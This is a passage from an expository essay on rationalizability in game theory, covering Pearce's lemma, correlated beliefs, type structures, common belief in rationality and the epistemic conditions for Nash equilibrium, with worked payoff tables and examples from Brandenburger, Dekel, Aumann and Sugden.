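The second condition refers to mixtures because of cases like Bernheim's four-by-four game. There, the first round deletes Ann's strategy of tossing a coin between a1 and a3 but keeps a1 and a3 themselves, so Bob may still believe she is equally likely to play either.

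The first condition compares s only with the remaining strategies, which is why Zoble calls this version "memory-less". Apt gives a short proof that this difference from Bernheim's version cannot matter in a finite game. Suppose s is the best of Ann's remaining strategies against some belief about the others' remaining strategies. Some strategy s\* is best against that belief among all her original strategies. No earlier round can have deleted s\*, because that belief was also allowed in every earlier round. So s\* is still among the remaining strategies, and s does at least as well against the belief, which makes s a best response in the original game too.

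### Why "never a best response" means "strictly dominated"

Pearce proved a lemma that avoids the need to check infinitely many beliefs in each round. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best response to no belief exactly when some other strategy, possibly a mixture, strictly dominates it. The handbook chapter *Epistemic Game Theory*, by Dekel and Siniscalchi, also credits a 1950 paper by Gale and Sherman for this result.

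Mark Dean's 2017 lecture *Rationalizability* has an example of a strategy that is dominated only by a mixed strategy. The table shows Ann's payoffs.

| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 2 |

If Ann thinks Bob will play L with probability p, her expected payoff is 3p − 1 from Top, 0 from Middle and 2 − 3p from Bottom. Top beats Middle if p is above 1/3, and Bottom beats it if p is below 2/3. At least one of these is true for every p, so Middle is never a best response. Neither Top nor Bottom alone dominates Middle, because each gives −1 in one of the columns, but any mixture of them that plays Top with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 does. A coin toss between them, for example, gives ½ in both columns.

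One half of the lemma is easy to prove. If a mixture gives Ann more than Middle in every column, it also gives her more on average, whatever probabilities she assigns to the columns. So Middle is not a best response to any belief.

The other half is less obvious, because Top beats Middle for some beliefs and Bottom beats it for others, and we have to find one mixture that beats it in both columns. We can draw each strategy as a point, with its payoff against L on the horizontal axis and its payoff against R on the vertical axis. Top is at (2, −1), Middle at (0, 0) and Bottom at (−1, 2), and the mixtures fill the triangle between them. A mixture strictly dominates Middle if its point lies above and to the right of Middle's, as the equal mixture of Top and Bottom does at (½, ½).

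Now suppose Middle's payoffs were different and no mixture dominated it. The triangle would not overlap with the region above and to the right of Middle. Both are *convex*, which means that they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. The separating-hyperplane theorem guarantees that we can draw a straight line between two such sets. This line has to pass through Middle, and it can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region on the upper right. We can therefore write it as

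p·x + (1 − p)·y = constant, with p between 0 and 1.

The left side is the expected payoff of a strategy at the point (x, y) if Bob plays L with probability p. No strategy lies above the line, so Middle is a best response to that belief. For example, if Middle gave 1 in each column, the line with p = ½ would work, because Middle would have an expected payoff of 1 and Top and Bottom would each have ½.

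Pearce used von Neumann's minimax theorem instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* sets out a version of his argument. Suppose Middle is never a best response. We invent a game in which Ann picks a row, an adversary picks a column, and the adversary pays Ann the amount by which her row beats Middle in that column. If the amount is negative, she pays him. This game has an equilibrium by von Neumann's theorem, in which Ann plays a mixture σ and the adversary plays a mixture τ.

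We can treat τ as a belief about Bob. Since Middle is not a best response to τ, some row beats Middle against τ, so Ann's expected winnings in equilibrium, v, are positive. The adversary already keeps her winnings as low as he can against σ, so no column brings them below v. This means σ beats Middle by at least v in every column and therefore strictly dominates it. In Dean's example both mixtures are coin tosses and v is ½.

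Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, used a more general separation theorem to extend the lemma to compact strategy sets. Zoble notes that the lemma does not hold in general for infinite games.

### A third player

With three players, it matters whether one of them may believe that the other two's choices are correlated. Bernheim and Pearce's concept, here called *BP-rationalizability*, requires independent beliefs, while *correlated rationalizability* drops this requirement. Brandenburger and Dekel's *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987) named the correlated version, connected it to a form of equilibrium, and gave an example in which the two versions differ.

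Ann chooses U or D, Bob chooses L or R, and Carol chooses A, B or C. Each cell lists the payoffs of Ann, Bob and Carol in that order.

| | Carol plays A | Carol plays B | Carol plays C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **U and L** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 1, 1, 0 |
| **U and R** | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **D and L** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **D and R** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 0, 0, 1 |

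For Carol, A is a bet that Ann plays U, and C is a bet that Ann plays D. B gives Carol a payoff of 0.7 if Ann and Bob match, by playing either (U, L) or (D, R).

Suppose Carol is certain that they will match and thinks the two ways of matching are equally likely. Then B gives her 0.7, while A and C each give her 0.5 in expectation, so B is her best response.

Suppose instead that she thinks Ann plays U with probability p and Bob, independently, plays L with probability q. Her expected payoff is p from A, 1 − p from C, and

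0.7 × [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

from B. The expression in brackets is an average of p and 1 − p, with weights q and 1 − q, so it cannot be larger than the larger of the two. B therefore gives Carol at most 70 percent of what she would expect from the better of A and C. No independent belief justifies it.

B is never a best response to an independent belief, yet no mixture of A and C dominates it. If Carol plays A with probability r and C otherwise, she expects r against U and L, and 1 − r against D and R. At least one of these is no more than 0.5, while B gives her 0.7 in both cases, so the mixture does worse than B in at least one of them.

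The rest of the game depends on whether Carol might play B. Under BP-rationalizability, Ann and Bob know that she will not. Against A and C, Ann always gets 1 from U and 0 from D, and Bob always gets 1 from L and 0 from R. Ann therefore plays U and Bob plays L. Carol can work this out and plays A, so each of them gets 1.

Under correlated rationalizability, we can't delete any strategy. If Ann expects Carol to play B and thinks Bob is equally likely to play L or R, then U and D both give her an expected payoff of 1, so both are best responses. The same goes for Bob's two strategies. Carol can justify A by being certain of U, C by being certain of D, and B by the correlated belief.

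Neither proof of Pearce's lemma produces an independent belief in a game like this. The separating hyperplane gives a probability for each of the four combinations of Ann's and Bob's choices, but these need not be the product of one probability for Ann and another for Bob. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, say this happens because the set of independent beliefs isn't convex. A belief that is certain of U and L is independent, and so is one that is certain of D and R, but an even mixture of the two is correlated. In the minimax proof, a single adversary picks Ann's and Bob's choices together, so τ may also be correlated. Using two separate adversaries would turn the problem into a three-player game, which von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover.

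If beliefs may be correlated, the lemma holds for any finite number of players. Iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies therefore leaves exactly the correlated rationalizable strategies, and BP-rationalizability may rule out more strategies.

### Should beliefs be independent?

Bernheim called correlation "nonsensical" in a purely non-cooperative setting, though he added in a footnote that one could easily relax the independence assumption to allow for informal communication beforehand. Brandenburger and Dekel considered independence appropriate in a laboratory where the players sit in separate rooms and only then learn what game they are playing, but they preferred correlated beliefs where players can coordinate through many signals that the model leaves out.

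Robert Aumann held that there are no grounds for excluding any probabilistic belief in advance. For example, two players who went to the same school might have similar dispositions. Bernheim replied in 1986, in a passage quoted by Hillas and Kohlberg, that the only substantive information in a pure game is the game itself, which everyone has. He argued that a school could make a difference only by teaching something else as well, which would not come from rationality.

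Hillas and Kohlberg take no position on this as an argument about equilibrium, but they reject it for rationalizability. Even if Carol is certain that Ann and Bob choose independently and have nothing in common except their rationality and their roles in the game, she may not know how rational people tend to play. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose between a risky and a safe option. They get 9 each if both take the risk and 8 each if both play safe, but if only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. Both taking the risk is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. If Carol saw Ann play safe, she would learn something about how people approach such games, and therefore about how Bob is likely to play.

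The same kind of uncertainty can justify B in Brandenburger and Dekel's game. Suppose Carol considers two cases equally likely: either 90 percent of people in Ann's and Bob's positions choose their first option (U for Ann, L for Bob), or only 10 percent do. In both cases Ann and Bob choose independently, and they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. B therefore has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.574, compared with 0.5 from A or C. If Carol knew which case she was in, she would choose A or C, with an expected payoff of 0.9.

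This seems to me the better argument, even on Bernheim's own terms. Even if only the game itself matters, its features might leave Carol unsure how people will play it, and Bernheim insisted that rationality alone often doesn't settle this. Hillas and Kohlberg add that if the distribution of play were commonly known, it should form a Nash equilibrium. So independence is easier to defend when players already know how people play than when they know only the rules and each other's rationality. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Dekel and Siniscalchi define rationalizability with correlated beliefs and treat independence as an additional restriction, which the players must commonly believe everyone satisfies.

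### The order of deletion

Bernheim's footnote about the order of deletion is mistaken and gives no example. Apt credits a 1990 paper by Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel with proving that the order does not matter when deleting strictly dominated strategies in finite games.

The order in which strictly dominated strategies are deleted doesn't affect which strategies remain, because a strictly dominated strategy stays dominated when other players lose some of their options. Suppose Ann deletes strategies in one order until she can delete no more, leaving a set X, and Bob, using a different order, deletes a strategy in X. Let s be the first such strategy. When Bob deleted it, every strategy in X was still present, so whatever dominated s did better than s against everything the other players have in X. Ann may already have deleted the strategy that dominated s, but in a finite game something she kept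 dominates that strategy, and therefore s as well. So Ann could have deleted s too, which contradicts the assumption that she had finished. The argument works for any number of players.

Weak dominance is different, even with two players. A game from Hillas and Kohlberg, here without its fourth row, shows why.

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
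| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top weakly dominates Bottom but does strictly better only against Z. If we delete Bottom first, X becomes Bob's best choice against both remaining rows. We then delete Y and Z, then Middle, leaving only Top and X. But we could start by deleting Z instead, since a coin toss between X and Y gives Bob ½ in every row and Z gives him 0. Top and Bottom then give Ann identical payoffs, so we no longer have a reason to delete Bottom. We can still delete Middle, which leaves two strategies for each player.

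In infinite games, the order of elimination can matter even for strict dominance. In one of Apt's examples, two players each name a natural number and receive that number as their payoff, so every number is strictly dominated by the next. Deleting them all at once leaves nothing, but if we delete all except 7 and then compare 7 only with the strategies that remain, it survives. The discrepancy disappears if we keep comparing strategies with all those in the original game, because 8 still dominates 7.

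### Apt's belief structures

Apt's more general theorem leaves open what counts as a belief. A *belief structure* is a set of possible beliefs for each player and a rule for narrowing that set as strategies are deleted. His main condition is that any belief possible in a smaller game must also be possible in a larger one. If this holds and we judge best responses in the original game, a justified strategy stays justified when more strategies are kept. Apt proves that the order of deletion then makes no difference, even in infinite games.

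He lists four kinds of belief from the literature. The table applies them to Carol's strategy B and to Apt's condition.

| Kind of belief | Used by | Can it justify B? | Meets the condition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A certain forecast of each player's choice | Bernheim | No | Yes |
| Independent probabilities | Bernheim, Pearce | No | Yes |
| Correlated probabilities | Brandenburger and Dekel | Yes | Yes |
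| Independent probabilities, none of them zero | Pearce, for cautious players | No | No |

Cautious players fail the condition because they must give positive probability to every opposing strategy that remains. If we delete one of Bob's strategies, Ann must give it probability zero, a belief she could not hold before. Apt finds this failure unsurprising, because Pearce had shown that in finite two-player games the best responses to cautious beliefs are exactly the strategies that are not weakly dominated.

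The kind of belief can also change the result in a two-player game. Apt's example of two firms setting prices, in which Bernheim's procedure deletes every price, assumes that each firm is certain what its rival will charge. If firms may be unsure, many prices survive. A price of 30 earns 30 × 70 = 2,100 if the rival charges more. Suppose a firm thinks that, for each p from 30 up to but not including 40, the rival will charge more than p with probability 2,100 ÷ [p(100 − p)], and that the rival will never charge more than 40. This leaves a probability of 0.875 that the rival charges exactly 40. Every price from 30 up to but not including 40 then has an expected profit of 2,100, and every other price has less, so 30 is a best response. We can justify any price below 50 in the same way, using only beliefs that the rival will also charge less than 50, so all these prices are rationalizable.

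## Common belief in rationality: what it implies and what equilibrium needs besides

Bernheim and Pearce both started from common knowledge of rationality and ended with a procedure for deleting strategies, but they connected the two informally. Bernheim's systems of beliefs include the choices that players consider possible, but not statements such as "Bob is rational" or "Ann believes that Bob is rational". In *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, Tan and Werlang (1988) built a model that includes such statements, following the approach of Armbruster and Böge's 1979 paper. This let them prove how many rounds of deletion each layer of belief in rationality justifies.

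### Hierarchies of beliefs

Ann's *first-order belief* is the probabilities she assigns to Bob's strategies. Bob has a first-order belief about Ann's strategies, which she can't observe, so she also has a *second-order belief*, a joint probability distribution over his strategy and his first-order belief. Her third-order belief covers his strategy and his first- and second-order beliefs, and so on. This infinite sequence is her *hierarchy of beliefs*.

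*Epistemic Game Theory* uses an example to show why the second-order belief has to cover Bob's strategy and his belief together. Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails, and both want to match. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either. She also thinks he is equally likely to be certain that she will choose heads or certain that she will choose tails. We can't tell from these two beliefs whether she considers him rational. She may think he will choose whatever he expects from her, which would be rational, or that he will choose the opposite, which would not.

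The different orders of belief must also agree with each other. If Ann's second-order belief gives a 60 percent chance that Bob chooses heads, her first-order belief must do the same. Tan and Werlang cite a mathematical result that Ann's hierarchy already determines her belief about Bob's entire hierarchy, and her belief about his belief about hers, so she needs no further beliefs beyond the hierarchy.

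In principle, we could discover a player's hierarchy of beliefs by offering bets. Ann could bet on Bob's choice, and Bob could bet on both her choice and her bets. *Epistemic Game Theory* warns that the bets would become part of the game and might change what the players expect.

### A structure with three types

Infinite sequences of beliefs are hard to work with, so in 1967 the economist John Harsanyi introduced a simpler representation, the *type structure*. It gives each player a set of types, and each type has a single belief about the other player's strategy and type. The other player's type also has such a belief, so we can work out beliefs of every order by moving from type to type. Types are only a device for representing hierarchies of beliefs.

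Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020) give a small example in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*. Ann and Bob each choose 1, 2 or 3. A player gets a payoff of 1 if they choose exactly one less than the other player or if both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. Choosing 3 always gives 0, while a coin toss between 1 and 2 gives ½ on average whatever the other player does, so the first round deletes 3. Choosing 2 gives a positive payoff only if the other player chooses 3, so the second round deletes 2, leaving only 1.

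Each player has the same three possible types:

| Type | Is certain that the other player chooses | Is certain that the other player's type is | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t₁ | 1 | t₁ | 1 |
| t₂ | 2 | t₃ | 1 |
| t₃ | 3 | t₃ | 2 |

Suppose Ann is of type t₂. Her first-order belief is that Bob will choose 2. She thinks he is of type t₃, so her second-order belief is that he will choose 2 while expecting her to choose 3. She also believes that he thinks she expects him to choose 3, and all her higher-order beliefs follow in the same way.

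### Defining belief in rationality

A type fixes what a player believes but not what the player does, so we look at pairs of a strategy and a type. A pair is *rational* if the strategy is a best response to the type's first-order belief. In the example, the rational pairs are (1, t₁), (1, t₂) and (2, t₃). The model also contains the pair (3, t₁), which describes a player who makes a mistake.

Let R¹ be the set of rational pairs. For each m from 1 upwards, a pair belongs to Rᵐ⁺¹ if

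- it belongs to Rᵐ, and
- its type gives probability 1 to the other players' pairs being in Rᵐ.

A player whose pair is in Rᵐ⁺¹ satisfies *rationality and m-th order belief in rationality*. A player whose pair is in all of these sets satisfies *rationality and common belief in rationality*.

In the example, (2, t₃) is in R¹ but not in R², because t₃ is certain that the other player will choose 3, which is never rational. (1, t₂) is in R² but not in R³, because t₂ thinks the other player is rational but also thinks that this player considers t₂ irrational. Only (1, t₁) is in every set, because t₁ is certain that the other player also chooses 1 and has type t₁.

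### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has two parts. The first is that, in any type structure, a player who satisfies rationality and m-th order belief in rationality chooses an (m+1)-rationalizable strategy, meaning one that survives m+1 rounds of deletion.

We can prove this one round at a time. If Ann is rational, her strategy is a best response to some belief, so it survives the first round. Now suppose every pair in Rᵐ has a strategy that survives m rounds, and Ann's pair is in Rᵐ⁺¹. She is certain that the others' pairs are in Rᵐ, so she is certain that their strategies survive m rounds. Her own strategy is a best response to this belief, so it survives round m+1.

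The second part is the converse. If the type structure is *complete*, then for every (m+1)-rationalizable strategy, some type that satisfies rationality and m-th order belief in rationality chooses it. A structure is complete if, for every probability distribution over the other players' strategies and types, each player has a type with that belief. Tan and Werlang state the converse for the set of all hierarchies and prove it elsewhere. The argument is short in a finite game.

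If Ann's strategy s survives the first round, it is a best response to some belief about the others' strategies. We can attach any types to those strategies, and completeness guarantees that some type of Ann's has the resulting belief. The strategy s and this type form a rational pair.

Suppose next that we have paired every strategy that survives m rounds with a type so that the pair is in Rᵐ. If Ann's strategy s survives round m+1, it is a best response to a belief about the others' strategies that survive m rounds. We attach to each of these strategies the type we found for it, which gives a belief about strategy-type pairs. By completeness, Ann has a type with this belief. With this type, she is certain that the others' pairs are in Rᵐ, and therefore in the larger sets R¹, …, Rᵐ⁻¹. Since s is a best response to her belief, s and this type form a pair in Rᵐ⁺¹.

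Common belief in rationality requires a single type to satisfy infinitely many conditions. *Epistemic Game Theory* assumes that type sets are compact and that beliefs vary continuously with type. The types that support a surviving strategy in successive rounds then form nested, nonempty compact sets. As in Bernheim's existence proof, such sets have a common element, so at least one type supports the strategy in every round.

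With three or more players, this theorem gives correlated rationalizability, because it allows Ann to believe that Bob's and Carol's choices are correlated. Tan and Werlang get BP-rationalizability by adding a second assumption: each player treats the others' choices as independent, is certain that the others do the same, and so on. In Brandenburger and Dekel's three-player game, Carol can rule out her strategy B because she treats the others' choices as independent. But Ann can rule it out only if she is certain that Carol is rational and has independent beliefs. Carol can settle on A only if she is certain that Ann has worked this out.

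### What an incomplete structure leaves out

The three-type structure is incomplete because, for example, none of its types thinks that 1 and 2 are equally likely. It still has a type for each strategy that survives each round, but many incomplete structures don't. If we kept only t₁, no rational player would choose 2, although 2 survives the first round. Strategy 2 is a best response only if 3 is sufficiently likely, and t₁ doesn't consider 3 possible.

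An incomplete structure can also change the final prediction. In Ann and Bob's first game, Top and Middle survive for Ann, and w and x survive for Bob. Suppose Ann has only one type, which is certain that Bob will play w, and Bob has only one type, which is certain that Ann will play Top. Rationality and common belief in rationality then leave only Top and w. The prediction is narrower because the model has no type of Bob that expects Middle and no type of Ann that expects x. Leaving out those types is an extra assumption about beliefs that doesn't follow from rationality.

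*Epistemic Game Theory* describes exactly which predictions can arise in this way. Each is a collection of strategies in which every strategy is a best response to some belief that the other players choose from the collection, and every other best response to that belief is also included. Conversely, every such collection is the prediction of some finite type structure. An analyst who doesn't know what else the players believe has to allow for all of these collections, which together contain exactly the correlated rationalizable strategies.

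We can build a complete structure by using every possible belief hierarchy as a type, although it then has infinitely many types. Small structures are useful for examples, and some researchers restrict beliefs deliberately. Level-k models, for instance, tie all beliefs to an anchor.

### Certainty, knowledge and one's own rationality

The proof uses beliefs held with probability 1 and doesn't require them to be true. Tan and Werlang's definition of "knowledge" of rationality concerns only what a player considers possible.

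Suppose Ann is of type t₁ and chooses 1, while Bob is of type t₃ and chooses 2. Ann is certain that Bob will choose 1, that he expects her to choose 1, and that he thinks she is rational. She is wrong about all three. The theorem still applies to her, because it concerns one player's beliefs at a time. In a game with several stages, we would also have to ask what she does when Bob's move surprises her.

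In a given finite game, players can be less than certain of each other's rationality and still be limited to the same strategies. In the number game, Ann prefers 2 to 1 only if she gives 3 a probability above one half. If she is 60 percent sure that Bob is rational, she chooses 1. *Epistemic Game Theory* cites a general result by Hu that a probability close enough to 1 can replace probability 1 at every level without changing which strategies rational players may choose.

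Ann also doesn't need to believe in her own rationality. The definition requires her to be rational and to hold particular beliefs about Bob. Some of these concern what he believes about her, so she may need to be certain that *he* thinks she is rational. But believing in her own rationality would not further help her predict what he will do.

*Epistemic Game Theory* leaves out players' beliefs about themselves because they are hard to discover through bets. Many models following Aumann include them. In such a model, if Ann is right about her own strategy and beliefs and believes she is rational, then she is. In a model without such beliefs, we have to assume her rationality separately, because she could have all the right beliefs about Bob and still choose badly.

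### Rationalizability as an equilibrium with signals

In 1974 Aumann extended Nash equilibrium to players who receive private signals before they choose. A strategy is then a plan that assigns a choice to each signal, and in equilibrium each player's plan is best given the others' plans. In the *subjective* version, players may disagree about how likely the signals are.

Brandenburger and Dekel use a small game to show that this version allows some strange behaviour. Ann chooses the row and Bob the column.

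| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **U** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |

Ann will learn which of two events has happened, and Bob won't. She is certain in advance that it will be the first, while he thinks the two are equally likely. She plans to play U after the first event and D after the second. D is strictly dominated, but planning to play it after the second event doesn't lower her expected payoff, because she gives that event probability zero. Bob thinks she will play D with probability one half, so he plays L, which gives him an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1.5.

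An *a posteriori equilibrium*, another of Aumann's concepts, excludes this plan. It requires each player's choice to be optimal after every signal, including signals the player thought impossible. Under this requirement, Ann always plays U and Bob plays R.

Brandenburger and Dekel proved that the strategies used in a posteriori equilibria are exactly the correlated rationalizable ones. To show that every correlated rationalizable strategy can be used in such an equilibrium, they imagine a mediator who privately recommends a rationalizable strategy to each player. In Bernheim's four-by-four game, Ann may hear a1 and believe that Bob was told b3. If Bob hears b3, he believes that Ann was told a3. We can choose beliefs for the other recommendations too, so that following each one is optimal.

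For the other direction, they collect all the strategies that players use in an a posteriori equilibrium. Each is a best response to some belief that the other players use strategies in the collection, so every strategy in it is correlated rationalizable. If we also require each player to treat the others' signals as independent of one another given his or her own, the same argument shows that the strategies are BP-rationalizable.

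Brandenburger and Dekel present this as a justification for using equilibrium concepts, because common knowledge of rationality alone leads to one. But an a posteriori equilibrium doesn't require the players to agree about anything that would narrow the prediction. Ann and Bob are right about each other's plans, but they can have completely different beliefs about how the mediator chooses the recommendations, so their mistakes about each other are now mistakes about the mediator.

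### The common prior

Aumann's 1987 theorem removes this disagreement by assuming a *common prior*: all the players have the same probabilities before receiving any private information, and their later beliefs differ only because their information does. If the players are also rational and their rationality is common knowledge, their choices follow a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies such that, if a mediator draws a combination from it and tells each player only his or her own part, every player does best by following the recommendation.

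In the four-by-four game, this assumption eliminates the whole guessing game. Let P(a1, b3) be the common probability that the mediator recommends a1 and b3. When Ann hears a1, she must expect at least as much from it as from a2. A comparison of the payoffs shows that this requires P(a1, b3) to be at least 2.5 times P(a1, b1). Similar comparisons for b1, a3 and b3 give

P(a1, b3) ≥ 2.5 × P(a1, b1) ≥ 2.5² × P(a3, b1) ≥ 2.5³ × P(a3, b3) ≥ 2.5⁴ × P(a1, b3).

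No positive number is at least 39 times itself, so all four probabilities are zero. The remaining comparisons then leave only a2 and b2. A common prior therefore rules out the overconfidence that the guessing game depends on.

The theorem also relies on a less visible assumption, that a player's choice reveals nothing about her opponent's choice beyond what her own beliefs already reflect. Suppose Ann thinks L and C are equally likely. Top gives her 7 against L and 0 against C, and Middle gives her 5 and 2, so both have an expected payoff of 3.5. Suppose also that, under the common prior, she plays Top only when Bob plays C, and Middle only when he plays L. An observer who knew the prior and saw her choose Top could tell that Middle would have been better. *Epistemic Game Theory* extends this to a full example with a common prior and common belief in rationality in which the distribution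 of play is not a correlated equilibrium.

To exclude such cases, we have to assume that a player's choice reveals nothing about the others beyond what the player's beliefs already reveal. This holds in Aumann's own model because a player's choice is part of the player's information.

Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, replies that the evidence may not determine a single rational belief. Savage accepted that two reasonable people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Sugden compares assuming a unique rational belief to assuming that every game has a unique rational solution, and calls both acts of faith.

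Sugden illustrates the problem with a version of Matching Pennies whose only equilibrium has each player choosing heads with probability 1/3. If the common prior assumption holds, both players must believe that A will choose heads with probability exactly 1/3. But A is then indifferent between heads and tails, so something other than the payoffs must settle the choice. We seem to have learned the exact probability of a psychological impulse without assuming anything about psychology. Sugden accepts the deduction but takes it as a reason to doubt the common prior.

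Tan and Werlang consider the common prior more plausible if the players have talked beforehand and agreed to use a randomising device. Many of the situations for which Bernheim proposed rationalizability do not meet these conditions.

### Conditions for Nash equilibrium

Tan and Werlang also formalise the traditional argument that a theory known to the players must recommend an equilibrium. Suppose a theory gives each player exactly one strategy. If the players are certain to three layers that everyone will follow the theory, and to two layers that everyone is rational, the recommended strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Tan and Werlang think this shows the weakness of Nash equilibrium as a concept, because the players have to know in advance what everyone will do.

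Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published less demanding conditions for two players in 1995. As *Epistemic Game Theory* restates them, each player must be certain that the other is rational, and must be both certain and correct about the other's first-order belief. The two first-order beliefs then form a Nash equilibrium.

To see why, let β be Ann's belief about Bob's choice and α his belief about hers. Ann is certain that Bob is rational and that his belief is α, so every strategy of his that has positive probability under β must be a best response to α. For the same reason, every strategy of hers that has positive probability under α is a best response to β. These are the conditions for α and β to form a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

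The equilibrium describes the players' beliefs rather than their choices, so neither player needs to randomise. Suppose that in Ann and Bob's first game, Ann assigns probability 1/3 to w, Bob assigns probability 2/3 to Top, and each is certain of the other's belief. These beliefs match the mixed equilibrium, but Ann may still choose Top while Bob chooses x, which gives each of them only 1.

Nash equilibrium requires each player to be right about the probabilities the other assigns, and two people who have just read the rules of a game have no obvious way to learn these. Equilibrium doesn't simply result from adding more layers of belief in rationality, since the argument needs only one.

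With three players, common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee equilibrium, even if each player knows the other two's beliefs completely. Tan and Werlang give an example in which the second player thinks the first will choose the strategy u with probability 1/3, while the third player thinks the probability is 2/3. No single mixed strategy for the first player can match both beliefs. To guarantee equilibrium, we therefore also have to assume that any two players agree about a third, and that each player treats the others' choices as independent.

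Aumann and Brandenburger derived both additions from a common prior and common knowledge of the players' first-order beliefs. *Epistemic Game Theory* again needs the extra assumption about what a player's choice reveals. It considers these results negative because they show how much one has to assume, and concludes that "equilibrium behavior cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone". It suggests learning may be a better justification for Nash equilibrium.

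### Sugden's objection

Sugden also doubts whether common knowledge of rationality is a coherent starting point, even when no common prior is assumed. The assumption requires Ann to have probabilities for Bob's choices. To work them out, she must predict his probabilities for her choices, which depend on his prediction of her probabilities, and so on. A rationalizable strategy has an endless chain of reasons behind it, but because the chain has no end from which an explanation could start, it can't explain why Ann accepted those reasons and not others.

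Sugden answers the objection that subjective probabilities never have a complete foundation by comparing Ann's problem with forecasting whether it will rain in Norwich in ten days. Experts may disagree about the rain, but each can point to climate records, current measurements and a theory of the weather. Common knowledge of perfect rationality is a theoretical assumption, so Ann has no comparable records of players who satisfy it. She has to deduce her probabilities from the theory's assumptions, which don't imply any in a game like Matching Pennies.

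This objection is strong against anyone who claims that players can derive all their beliefs from common knowledge of rationality, but that claim is not part of the theorem. *Epistemic Game Theory* interprets such results as showing what an observer can conclude about players' choices if the observer knows only that their beliefs meet certain conditions. It treats common belief in rationality as a benchmark, like perfect competition in economics, not as a description of real people. Ann's probabilities may come from experience, temperament or a hunch, but then explaining how she got them requires something besides rationality.

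### Cautious drivers and a different model of reasoning

Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, argue that the standard approach also leads to paradoxes under a different definition of "rational", which requires players to treat the others' choices as independent and to be cautious. A cautious player gives positive probability to every strategy that is rational for another player and zero probability to the rest.

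In one of their examples, two drivers approach each other on a road with a shared middle lane for overtaking. Each can stay in or pull out. Each gets 0 if both pull out and 1 otherwise. Staying in is always a best response, but pulling out is a best response only for a driver who is certain the other will stay in.

Suppose it is rational for Ann to pull out. Bob must then consider it possible that she will, so pulling out isn't rational for him. If pulling out isn't rational for Ann, Bob is certain that she will stay in, so pulling out is rational for him. In every model of this kind, pulling out is therefore rational for exactly one of the drivers. But because the game is symmetric, the drivers can't work out from the game alone which one it is.

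With three players, the result is a contradiction. Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at a hotel, where each can eat in the restaurant or in his room. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. If eating in the restaurant is rational for Tom, it isn't rational for Harry. It is then rational for Dick, and so it isn't rational for Tom. If it isn't rational for Tom, the same steps show that it is. No model of the standard kind can therefore represent all three men as cautious.

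A third game yields a conclusion that seems too strong. Ann chooses a row and Bob a column.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Second** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Third** | −1, 3 | 1, 5 |

Third is never a best response. If Second were rational for Ann, a cautious Bob would have to consider it possible and would prefer Left. Ann would then be certain of Left and prefer First, so Second can't be rational. This leaves only First, against which Bob is indifferent. But First is Ann's best choice only if she assigns Left a probability of at least 2/3. The model therefore implies that Bob is likely to break the tie in favor of Left, although how he breaks it should be up to him.

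Cubitt and Sugden trace these problems to the assumption that every strategy must be either rational or not. They propose a model based on David Lewis's account of common knowledge, in which the players share a set of premises and rules of inference, and each attributes the same reasoning to the others. The players may conclude that a strategy is permissible or that it is impermissible, or they may be unable to conclude either.

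*The Reasoning-Based Expected Utility Procedure* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2009) describes how to apply such reasoning in rounds. All strategies start unclassified. A strategy becomes permissible if it is a best response to every belief still allowed, and impermissible if it is a best response to none. In the next round, players must give positive probability to the permissible strategies and zero to the impermissible ones, but may hold any beliefs about the rest. Later rounds never reverse earlier conclusions, so the procedure avoids the dependence on order that affects the deletion of weakly dominated strategies.

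On the road, staying in becomes permissible for both drivers in the first round. Pulling out is a best response to some of the remaining beliefs but not to others, so it stays undecided for both. The same happens with the hotel restaurant. In the third game, the procedure rules out Third and permits Left, but leaves First, Second and Right undecided. Cubitt and Sugden prove that their model is consistent for every finite game and every coherent standard of rationality they can express in it. When their model classifies every strategy, it gives the same answer as the standard model.

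Defenders of the standard model can point out that the paradoxes come from the added conditions. Cubitt and Sugden themselves prove that Aumann's original model is consistent for every finite game. Without the added condition of caution, either driver may pull out and any of the three men may eat in the restaurant, because a rational player may be certain that the other will stay away. All these strategies are rationalizable, and the players' beliefs may turn out to be wrong.

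Defenders can also represent caution differently. *Epistemic Game Theory* describes players who consider every strategy possible, including irrational ones, but are almost certain that the others are rational and equally cautious, almost certain that the others are almost certain of this, and so on. If "almost certain" means a high enough probability, this leads to deleting weakly dominated strategies once, then strictly dominated ones repeatedly. Both drivers then stay in, and Tom, Dick and Harry eat in their rooms. Cubitt and Sugden accept that such changes can avoid some of the paradoxes, but object that the changed models still don't represent how players reach their conclusions.

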